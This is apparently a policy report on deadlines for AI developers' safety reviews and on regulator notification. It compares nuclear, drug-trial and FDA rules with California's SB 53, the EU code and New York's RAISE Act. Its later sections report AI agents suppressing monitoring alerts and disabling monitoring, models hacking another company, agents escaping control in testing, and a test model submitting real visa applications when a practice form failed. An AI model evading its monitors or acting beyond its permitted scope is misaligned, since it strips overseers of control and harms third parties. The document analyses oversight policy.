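The survey also asked how companies handle reports from staff. Anthropic said that since February its staff have been able to ask informally whether something breaks its policy, which would suit a tester who isn't sure that a review is overdue. Meta said it was developing a process that would send every report to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer presumably helps decide when models go into use. Because a complaint about a late review may not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, that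 officer could end up judging a delay that suited their own plans.

The Future of Life Institute's survey gave companies several options for how quickly they promise to deal with a report. The stronger options promised a final outcome within 90 days, and the strongest let staff go to regulators if the company missed its deadlines. One company chose an option that promises an acknowledgement within 7 days and updates within 30, but sets no deadline for an outcome. A future survey could ask each company for the age of its oldest open review of a model that its staff already use.

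## Deadlines, extensions and what follows a missed date

A due date in a register only helps if something happens when it passes. Since 1991, a company in the US nuclear industry that finds a possible defect in a safety part has had to either finish evaluating it within 60 days or tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when it will.

### Sixty days or a letter

The rule covers parts on which a reactor's safety depends, such as valves, relays and cables in emergency systems. It concerns "deviations", meaning departures from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. Some deviations are trivial and others could disable emergency cooling, so the company has to work out whether a given one could create a "substantial safety hazard". This evaluation is the nearest nuclear equivalent of an AI developer's safety review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to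 comply or existence of a defect* sets out these steps:

1. The company evaluates the deviation as soon as practicable, and in all cases within 60 days of discovering it.
2. If it can't finish in time, it sends the NRC an interim report before the 60 days are up. The report should describe the deviation and state when the evaluation will end.
3. Once an evaluation has found a defect, a director or responsible officer must hear about it within five working days.
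4. The officer notifies the NRC within two days of hearing this, and sends a written report within 30 days.

A supplier that can't do the evaluation itself has five working days to tell its customers, so that they can do it.

The 60 days start at "discovery", which means the completion of the documents that first identify the deviation. An engineer's suspicion doesn't start them. This definition comes from a copy of the rule and its official explanation that an NRC official sent to a valve maker in 1994 (Jones, 1994). It makes the start date easy to prove, but it favours companies whose staff are slow to write things down, as General Motors' were.

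The 60-day rule doesn't require anyone to stop using the part during the evaluation, although other nuclear rules may. The 60-day rule also lets a company skip the evaluation if its responsible officer knows that the NRC already has written notice of the defect. So a company that is fairly sure a part is bad can report it without finishing the analysis.

### Fourteen years without a limit

In 1974 Congress required company directors to notify the NRC "immediately" of any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC's first version of the rule, in 1977, gave officers two days to report a defect once they knew of it, but set no limit on the evaluation that came before. In October 1980 Victor Stello, the NRC's head of inspection, warned in an internal memo that suspected hazards could stay under evaluation for "an indefinite time". He was especially worried that a defect could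 cause an accident at a working plant while the supplier was still evaluating it.

The memo appears in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC Management of Reporting Requirements Under 10 CFR Part 21* (1990), which also describes how long the NRC took to fix the rule. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the NRC promised to propose changes by August 1980. Its staff made their first formal proposal in December 1985, and the commissioners rejected it. Three more proposals had followed by August 1989. The commissioners wanted the rule to require evaluations "as soon as practicable", with a specific number of days given only in the explanation published alongside it. That number was 30 at first, and the staff later raised it to 60.

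The NRC's internal auditor, the Inspector General, asked the agency's lawyers whether a number in the explanation would be binding. They answered in November 1990 that explanatory text has no legal force of its own, so the 60 days "would have no binding effect as a deadline".

The lawyers also noticed that the draft would have put companies with firm deadlines at greater legal risk than companies with vague ones. It required companies to write "nominal" time limits into their own procedures. Missing a nominal limit would not normally break the rule, but a company that had written down a definite limit would break it by being late. California's SB 53 could have the same effect on AI developers, since missing a review date can break that law only if the developer's own framework sets one.

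Of the NRC and utility officials who answered the auditors, 69% thought the rule needed a time limit, and some said suppliers would otherwise keep stretching out their evaluations. The NRC's chairman, Carr (1991), doubted in *Resolution of the Office of the Inspector General Report Recommendation* that the problem was significant or that a fixed limit would help enforcement much. But he accepted that it might avoid arguments about whether a company had taken a reasonable time, and agreed to reconsider. Later that month, Chilk (1991), in *Resolution of the Office of the Inspector General Report Recommendations*, passed on the commissioners' decision to consider a fixed period, with a report to the NRC from any company that couldn't meet it. The commissioners expected some of these interim reports and asked the staff to explain what the NRC would do with them.

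Industry had objected that 30 days was too short for complex problems and would make companies report harmless ones as a precaution. Several commenters preferred a standard of reasonableness. The NRC replied that companies could evaluate most deviations within 60 days and send an interim report about the rest. It also said they must avoid long gaps caused by administrative problems or absent staff. The new rule took effect on 29 October 1991.

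The rule hasn't been easy to follow. The NRC acknowledged in *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance Under 10 CFR Part 21* (2018) that the wider set of reporting rules had caused compliance problems since 1977, and that earlier guidance hadn't reduced the number of violations its inspectors found.

### When the regulator loses the file

The auditors also found that the NRC itself put off dealing with the reports it received. Its log listed 966 documents from 1986 to 1989, and 199 of them were still open. Of the reports from 1986, 61 were unresolved.

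Some reports had been lost or overlooked. The branch that inspected suppliers had never received 59 reports assigned to it from 1986 and 1987. One regional office took no action on its reports because it didn't know that a code in the log meant it should. At the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, the operator didn't know about 67 reports that might have applied to it, because NRC headquarters staff hadn't passed them on.

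A closed entry didn't necessarily mean that the problem had been resolved, either. The auditors followed four reports that the log's managers had sent to technical branches. One was resolved, one had received no action, and the auditors couldn't tell what had happened to another. The fourth was still open, though the log showed it as closed in March 1988. In 1989, 63% of closures carried a code meaning that the supplier's or plant's own actions were sufficient, and NRC staff told the auditors that many of these files contained only the original report.

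The log also exaggerated the backlog, since many entries were follow-up letters or were unrelated to the rule. The NRC replied that it first screened every report for urgent dangers, and that by September 1990 it had finished about 95% of its reviews of reports from 1987 and 84% of those from 1989. It also had other ways of catching faulty equipment, including inspectors based at the plants. The lost reports show that a company can meet a reporting deadline without anyone acting on its report, though they don't show that any reactor was in danger.

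Many companies also shifted their work to the NRC by sending in "potential" defects that they hadn't evaluated. The auditors found that the NRC usually decided these weren't significant without documenting why. The NRC denied that it was doing the companies' job for them. An AI regulator that accepts interim reports could fall into the same habit, and developers could treat its silence as approval.

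### Extensions that repeat

The 60-day rule doesn't limit how often a company can move its end date. The interim report should give a date, but the rule sets no consequence for missing it.

RSCC Wire & Cable, a cable maker in Connecticut, reported a problem promptly but then pushed back its date for containing it. According to its *Part 21 Retraction of Final Notification* (2024), the company discovered on 23 July 2024 that it had shipped a reel of insulated wire it had set aside as off standard. It reported this two days later, well inside the limit, and sent a final report in August. In September it withdrew that report because its corrective work had turned up more to check, and estimated that it would contain the problem by 30 September. Within weeks RSCC Wire and Cable (2024) had moved the date to 4 October and asked the NRC how the 60 days applied.

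By the following February the employee who had dealt with the NRC had left the company, and a colleague wrote that the work was continuing (Grosso, 2025, *Part 21 Ongoing Evaluation*). In April 2026 Grosso reported that RSCC was still waiting for customers to send samples and would continue until it had tested them all, but gave no date for finishing (Grosso, 2026, *Part 21 Ongoing Evaluation*). The NRC's *Part 21 Reports*, a public log, had 21 entries for the case by June 2026, almost two years after the first.

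RSCC doesn't appear to have been hiding anything. It reported early, kept sending updates, gave customers their results and had found no problem in the samples tested by April. The delay was partly outside its control. But it had in effect replaced a deadline with a monthly letter, and a company with worse motives could do the same.

In the log, fourteen files that the NRC opened in 2025 include an interim report. Judging by their titles, eleven went on to a final report, a notice of a defect or a closure, after a median of 55 days and a maximum of 118. The other three end with updated interim reports from March and April 2025, with nothing further by June 2026. Most companies therefore seem to use the extension as the NRC intended, but a minority of cases seem to stay open much longer. The longest delays can involve important equipment. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company,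 filed an interim report in June 2024 about a valve in a reactor's emergency cooling system, and the log shows its final evaluation in May 2026.

Interim reports are still an improvement on the situation Stello saw in 1980, because the NRC now knows that these evaluations exist and can ask about them. Limiting repeated extensions would require a further rule, such as requiring the regulator's approval for a second extension or capping the total length.

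### The EU code's dates

Under the EU code, a developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The 15 business days of grace described earlier apply only to that report, not to the risk assessment behind it. To get this extra time, the developer must submit an interim report. Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the interim report to include the developer's justification for accepting the risks and an account of how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The developer can therefore postpone the details only after it has decided to accept the risks, whereas a nuclear company can submit an interim report while the decision is still open and the part is in use.

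This makes the EU extension much safer, and the cap of 15 business days means it can't be renewed indefinitely. The code doesn't specify how the AI Office should judge a developer's good faith, but a developer that has used the full 15 days for each of its last four models would presumably have to justify the delay more fully.

Deadlines are looser after release. When something undermines an earlier assessment, Measure 7.6 gives the developer "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. Nuclear companies had asked for much the same standard. A regulator can enforce it, but only after an argument about what was reasonable, and Carr hoped a fixed limit would avoid that argument. For unresolved serious incidents, the same code calls for a new report at least every four weeks. That rule could easily be extended to updates that are taking a long time.

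The developer must share an update with the AI Office within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which the code defines as having received the approvals that the developer's own procedures require. If testers finish an update in March but an executive doesn't sign it until June, it is on time as long as the AI Office receives it within five business days of the signature.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the code counts the model as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The exemption for an imminent successor is sensible because it avoids two reports on successive models within weeks, but a launch can slip. If a developer skips its June update because it plans a July release, then delays the release to October, it will have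 gone ten months without a review by then. The exemption would be safer if it ended when the planned launch date passed.

### Deadlines that nobody enforces

Medicine has had legal deadlines long enough to show how people respond to them. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing the main data collection. Sponsors that miss the deadline can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

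In a 2020 paper in The Lancet, Oxford researchers Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre tested how well this worked. They downloaded the register's records every month between March 2018 and September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these (41%) on time and another 23% late, leaving about 1,500 with no results. The median time from completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 days past the limit. Compliance hadn't improved since July 2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

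The odds of complying with reporting deadlines were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and government, and about twelve times as high for sponsors running many trials as for those running few. Concealment alone would explain this pattern poorly, since a small university team with no reporting office will miss deadlines even if its results are excellent. Large AI developers have less excuse, because the rules that bind them mostly apply to companies with hundreds of millions in revenue.

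The US system for testing drugs in children has a formal procedure for late studies. A company seeking approval for a new drug must often study it in children as well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can defer these studies so that adults don't have to wait for the drug. The FDA sets a due date, and a company that needs longer must ask at least 90 days before that date and supply a new timeline. If the date passes without the study or an extension, the FDA sends a letter of non-compliance and publishes it along with the company's reply.

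In a 2019 paper in JAMA Pediatrics, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 222 studies in children that the FDA had required for drugs and new uses approved from 2007 to 2014. By December 2017, after a median follow-up of almost seven years, companies had completed 75, about a third. Some of the others weren't legally late, because their deadlines hadn't arrived or the FDA had extended them. Studies in children are also hard to do, because parents hesitate to enroll them and some of the diseases are rare in children. But doctors were prescribing many of these drugs to children without the evidence the law was meant to produce.

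Congress deliberately kept the penalty mild. The FDA can treat a drug as wrongly labelled if its study in children is missing, but can't withdraw its approval for that reason, because withdrawal would harm the adults who need the drug. An AI regulator would face a similar problem with a model that hospitals or businesses already rely on, which is a good reason to finish the review before they start using it.

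### Reviews that finish just in time

Enforcing a deadline can also do harm. Since 1993 the FDA has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, in exchange for fees from the companies. In a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine paper, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether these targets affected safety. They found that approvals bunched in the last weeks before the target date, and compared drugs approved in the final two months with those approved at other times.

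The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for last-minute approvals as for ordinary ones, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. If 2% of ordinary approvals ended in withdrawal, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of last-minute ones did. But withdrawals are rare, so the 5.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

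FDA staff challenged the data and the conclusion in the same journal that July, and Carpenter's group defended its finding. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs could change the result considerably. The last-minute drugs might also have been riskier however long the FDA took, because easy decisions come early and hard ones use all the available time. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the target date, which were presumably hard cases too. In a larger 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues found the same bunching and more safety problems among the drugs approved just before the date, and suggested that the pressure cut short the final discussions. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly believable, but its size isn't settled.

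AI developers have their own target date, the launch, and outside testers often get very little time before it. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. Some of them are:

| Model and release | Outside tester | Time to test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
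| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5, which METR could access four weeks before release, came close to the 20 business days expected under the EU code. These figures leave out the developers' own testing, which can last longer, and many developers publish no figure for outside testers. The table therefore can't show how long a typical model spends in testing, but it shows that a few days of outside testing is not unusual.

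Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the most telling example of a launch date limiting safety testing. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch on 5 February. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. That was honest, and better than a hurried clean result, but Anthropic still launched the model on schedule without the assessment.

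A safety review needs a minimum testing period as well as a deadline, because otherwise a developer can meet any deadline by testing less. A rule might require 20 business days of outside testing, starting when the testers have a version close to the final one, and a recorded decision within 60 days of the event that triggered the review.

### What a late developer should face

The mildest consequence of a missed date is publicity, which costs a regulator almost nothing and gives journalists and customers a simple fact to report. It probably works best when lateness is rare. When more than half of all trial sponsors miss their deadline, appearing on a list of late sponsors is not very embarrassing. Publicity can also punish the wrong company, because only companies that publish exact dates can be seen to miss them. A regulator can fix that by setting the dates itself, or at least by making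 every developer state one.

Daily fines grow with the delay, while the penalty from publicity does not. They failed for clinical trials because nobody imposed them, but their size also matters. In the earlier worked example, leaving the review open saved the developer $20 million. A fine of $10,000 a day would take five and a half years to cancel that saving, and cancelling it within 60 days would require about $333,000 a day. A fine that large would be hard to ignore, but it would also give the developer a strong reason to do the review badly, because a superficial report would stop the fine as quickly as a good one.

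An automatic hold in the access control system would stop the developer from using a model until its review was finished. Nobody would have to argue about the size of the penalty, since the developer would lose what it was gaining from the delay. But a hold creates the most pressure to rush, because a whole engineering department would be waiting for the testers to sign off. It would also tempt a developer to call early use "testing". And it would work badly for a model already on sale, for the same reason that Congress didn't let the FDA withdraw drugs over missing studies in children.

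A partial hold on a model whose review is overdue might avoid the worst effects of withdrawing it. The developer could keep serving existing users but couldn't add new ones, connect the model to new tools or use it to train a successor. Existing users wouldn't suddenly lose the model, and the developer would still have a growing reason to finish the review. The hold should apply to internal use too.

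When a review is overdue, the model is presumed dangerous but stays in use. This presumption rewards hollow tests, as the worked example showed, and can also remove the reason to test at all. Suppose a developer built strong safeguards against biological misuse for its last model and can apply them to the new one at no extra cost. The presumption then adds no burden, so the developer has no reason to finish the review. Users would be protected, but nobody would learn whether the new model had passed the next threshold, where those safeguards are no longer enough. The presumption should therefore get stricter with time. After 60 days the developer might have to assume that the model had reached the lowest threshold it hadn't ruled out, and after 120 days the one above that.

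Nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough for some dangers, possibly including loss of control. A developer that had to presume such a danger would have no safeguards known to be adequate, so the presumption would amount to a hold. The rule should state this in advance, because a developer that discovers it only after the 60 days have passed will have a strong incentive to argue that they never started.

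## Notifying a regulator

A regulator can't enforce a deadline if nobody tells it that the date has passed. A developer could give a regulator four kinds of notice about a safety review:

- In a start notice, it reports that a review has begun and when it should end.
- In a delay notice, it reports that a review won't finish on time.
- In a findings notice, it reports what a finished review concluded.
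- In a harm notice, it reports that something has already gone wrong.

Older rules include the first two kinds of notice. The monthly lists that General Motors gave its regulator worked much like start notices, and the nuclear industry's interim reports are delay notices.

AI laws mostly require notices of findings and harm. The transparency report that SB 53 requires when a model is released and the EU code's Model Report are both findings notices, and incident reports are harm notices. The closest to a start notice is in the EU's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office then knows that the model exists and can work out which reviews should follow. The closest to a delay notice is the interim report that the EU code calls for when a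 Model Report is late, but it covers late paperwork, not a late decision.

A developer with an unfinished review has no findings to report, and if nothing has visibly gone wrong, it has no harm to report either. The regulator hears nothing, just as it would from a company whose reviews were all up to date.

### "Any assessment"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly coordinates disaster response, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own staff's use of its models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives to the office in writing.

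The invented developer in the register example gave a new model to all its engineers on 12 January and still hadn't finished the review on 30 June. Two quarterly summaries came due in that time. Does the developer have to mention the model in either of them?

Read literally, the sentence requires a summary of any assessment but doesn't require anyone to carry out an assessment. "Any assessment" means whichever assessments there are, so a developer that has finished none sends nothing.

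The state could reasonably argue that a company must summarize even an unfinished assessment. SB 53 doesn't define "assessment", so five months of test results could count as one without a conclusion. A quarterly duty also makes little sense if a company can avoid it by not finishing its work, and the law directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. But the literal reading, that only a finished assessment must be summarized, is probably stronger, since a legislature that wanted summaries of unfinished assessments would likely have said so. No court has decided the point.

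The quarterly schedule is also slow compared with the pace of model launches. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. A quarter lasts 13 weeks, so if a company's launch plans are unrelated to its reporting calendar, there is a 7 in 13 chance that no quarterly date falls within a six-week period of internal use. Cal OES would then learn about the internal use only after the model was announced.

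### Whether the framework fills the gap

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, which must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty might apply to the unfinished review.

If the framework commits the developer to finishing a review within 60 days of giving a model to more than 100 employees, the developer in the example has been breaking the law since mid-March. If the framework promises only to assess internal risks "periodically, as appropriate", the same developer has probably done nothing illegal by June, and it might be hard to say when it would. Both commitments describe an approach, which is all SB 53 requires. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for legislators just before the bill passed, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular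 standards" for what developers disclose.

So the duty to follow the framework prevents indefinite delay only if the developer has written a date into the framework, as Anthropic has for its Risk Reports but OpenAI hasn't for its lighter evaluations.

A firm date in the framework can make a delay illegal, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report its own breach, so Cal OES would still receive nothing in March. The state might find out if a tester complained through the channels that SB 53 protects, or if the Attorney General demanded documents for some other reason.

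SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A developer might break that ban if it wrote to Cal OES that its internal reviews were going well while one was four months late, unless it had acted reasonably and in good faith. Sending nothing would avoid that risk, which gives a company with an overdue review a small extra reason to stay quiet.

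Maheshwari and colleagues propose a better trigger for reporting. Developers would write a risk report whenever they deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it why the model is safe to deploy. They designed a single format that would satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, which addresses companies' fair complaint about having to report the same facts to several governments. But their guide has no legal force, and developers would judge for themselves whether a model is "substantially" more capable or riskier.

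A smaller change to SB 53 would deal with the silence directly. The Legislature could require each quarterly summary to list open assessments with their start and due dates, and require a developer with none to confirm that in writing. Tax authorities do the same when they require a business to file a return for a period in which it owed nothing, so that a missing return means the business is late.

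### What legislators took out in 2025

SB 53 was stricter before its final amendments, which legislators made in early September 2025 to address the concerns of its opponents. The bill had already passed the Assembly committee once, by ten votes to none. Several of the changes affect what the state can learn about a stalled review:

| Subject | Before the amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal use | Covered by public disclosure rules | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
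| Independent audits | Yearly, starting in 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader categories | Some categories count only if they cause actual harm |
| Contractors who report concerns | Protected | Not protected under SB 53 |

The audits would have checked whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An auditor would therefore have had good reason to ask about an overdue review. Because the audits were dropped and the internal assessments are confidential, Cal OES is the only outside body that routinely receives any information about models used inside the company.

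As enacted, SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the reports of critical safety incidents that developers send, but not the internal-use summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision allowing this doesn't mention the summaries. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and the public can't request them under the state's public records law.

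Some of this secrecy is justified. An assessment of internal risks might describe a hole in the company's security or explain how a model evaded its monitors, and the Legislature found that publishing such material could threaten public safety. But the same rule also covers the dates, which would be of little use to an attacker.

### When something has gone wrong

Rules on notifying regulators of harm are the most developed part of AI law. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a summary by The Paypers, describes New York's rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Measure 9.3 of the EU code sets the EU deadlines.

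| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days of discovery |
| SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
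| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, most critical safety incidents require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

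When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, concluded that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, has called this gap in its coverage a mistake.

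In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a new White House task force then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Until governments settle such rules, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*.

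The federal process could also affect which incidents are reported to California. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict, even if that standard doesn't require reports to go to California. If Cal OES used this option, a developer could choose to report incidents only to the federal government. The quarterly summaries would continue, because the option covers only incident reports.

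California may tighten its own rules first. In September the Governor ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, would cut the reporting period from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI asked for part of this in August, when it wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The November recommendations listed by CalMatters do not address late reviews.

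### Investigations that don't end

A report that arrives within 48 hours can contain only the basic facts, so what the developer has to send afterwards matters a lot. The investigation after an incident is also a review, and a company can leave it unfinished like any other.

SB 53 does little to make companies finish investigating an incident. The first report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but doesn't have to. A company could meet the 15-day deadline with one paragraph and never complete its investigation.

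The EU code is stricter. While a serious incident is unresolved, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. But the code sets no deadline for resolving the incident, so a developer could keep investigating and sending updates indefinitely and never have to send a final report. It could also end the updates by declaring the incident resolved once the immediate damage had stopped, before anyone understood the cause.

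The four-weekly reports are still the closest thing AI rules have to a delay notice for a substantive question. GovAI recommends going further, with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also require developers to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they do. Those checks would need a deadline for each fix, which neither SB 53 nor the EU code now sets.

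### Penalties and the power to ask

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. In the earlier example, leaving a review open saved the developer $20 million, so the state would need to prove 20 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the gain. Under the $10 million cap in the previous bill, two violations would have been enough. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a review that is a year late counts as one violation or several.

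New York's maximum penalty is also $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones. Neither sum would matter much to a company with billions in revenue, but a lawsuit can hurt its reputation and force it to hand over documents.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million. The EU code is voluntary, so the fine is for breaking the Act, not the code.

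Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers. These powers could be very useful against indefinite deferral, because the AI Office could ask a developer for a list of its open risk assessments and their due dates without a new law. But it would have to think of asking, and ask often enough to notice a stalled review.

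California's experience suggests that regulators get information slowly if they ask for it only after an incident. The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. These are one side's allegations in a case that has barely begun, but they show that a state without routine notices must first suspect a problem, then argue about which documents it can see.

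### Auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits, a safeguard California dropped. An auditor with access to a register of open reviews could find a late review that nobody had reported. But audits happen only once a year, so they work best as a check on whether the company has sent the required notices.

Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous, of the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that they keep getting work. California's November proposals include licences that the state could revoke, and suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies. The state has already passed one law on organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom's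 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes an order to speed up both.

Having the state assign auditors would weaken the commercial pressure, though the state would need to know the field well enough to choose them. Auditors would also still need firm commitments to check. If a framework sets no review dates, an auditor may have to conclude that the company is following it even if reviews are delayed.

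Britain has neither audits nor a duty to notify. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting, weak controls on using models internally before release, and a lack of powers to restrict or halt a model. The UK AI Security Institute tests many leading models, but it isn't a regulator, and the committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't guarantee that they will disclose delays to internal safety reviews.

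### What regulators have published

So far the public has learned almost nothing from these reporting rules. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page for California's reporting portal, explains that developers can submit incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments, but doesn't give the number submitted. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies that rogue AI agents had breached. None of these sources was a regulator passing on what a developer had to report.

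SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The threshold for an incident is high, so the first total could easily be zero. The report won't have to cover internal-use summaries, including how many developers sent one. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on employees' complaints. A tester's complaint about a stalled review could in principle be counted there, but outsiders wouldn't be able to recognise it.

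It is hard to judge from public information whether developers are complying. The Associated Press reports, citing the state's lawsuit, that OpenAI announced in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That might count as a critical safety incident under the clause on deceptive models, depending on whether the agents had acted deceptively and how much they had raised the risk of catastrophe. Any report OpenAI sent to Cal OES is confidential, and there is no public sign that it decided no report was due.

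### Whether a delay notice is worth the trouble

The main arguments against requiring delay notices are that the regulator would receive more paperwork than it could handle, that officials lack the skill to understand the notices, and that companies would fear disclosure.

The number of notices should be manageable. If a dozen developers each started 20 safety reviews a year and a quarter of the reviews ran late, the regulator would receive 60 delay notices a year, or a little more than one a week. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission logged about 240 documents a year in the late 1980s and lost track of many of them, so even 60 notices would need someone assigned to follow them up. Widening incident reports to include near misses would create far more work. OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 cases of agents slipping out of its control in testing, and the number will probably grow as companies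 run more agents, whereas delay notices would increase only with the number of reviews.

Notices of delayed reviews are also easy to read. Anyone can see that a review due in March is still open in June and that 900 engineers are using the model, whereas judging a summary of a biological risk assessment takes a specialist. A specialist is still needed to decide whether "no adequate test exists" is a good reason for a delay. The regulator could start by sending that person the few cases where reviews of widely used models keep being delayed.

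Even so, skilled staff may be the tightest limit. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort incident information as one of the design choices California still has to make. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, they argue that early choices like this will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One author has since joined Cal OES, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI, which hints at the competition for skilled people.

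Whether to keep notices confidential is a harder trade-off. Companies that expect their notices to become public will write less in them and may open fewer reviews. But if notices stay secret, customers and journalists can't put pressure on the company, and the public can't check whether the regulator is following up. The nuclear regulator publishes its interim reports, but those concern equipment such as valves and cables. An AI developer's reasons for a delay could reveal more about how to misuse its model.

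Publishing only part of the notice would deal with much of this. The regulator could publish the company's name, the type of review and the number of days overdue, and keep the explanation confidential. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, a promise of lenient treatment for companies that report incidents early and candidly. The same protection could cover a developer that gives notice before the review is due, but it shouldn't extend to one that does so only after an employee has complained.

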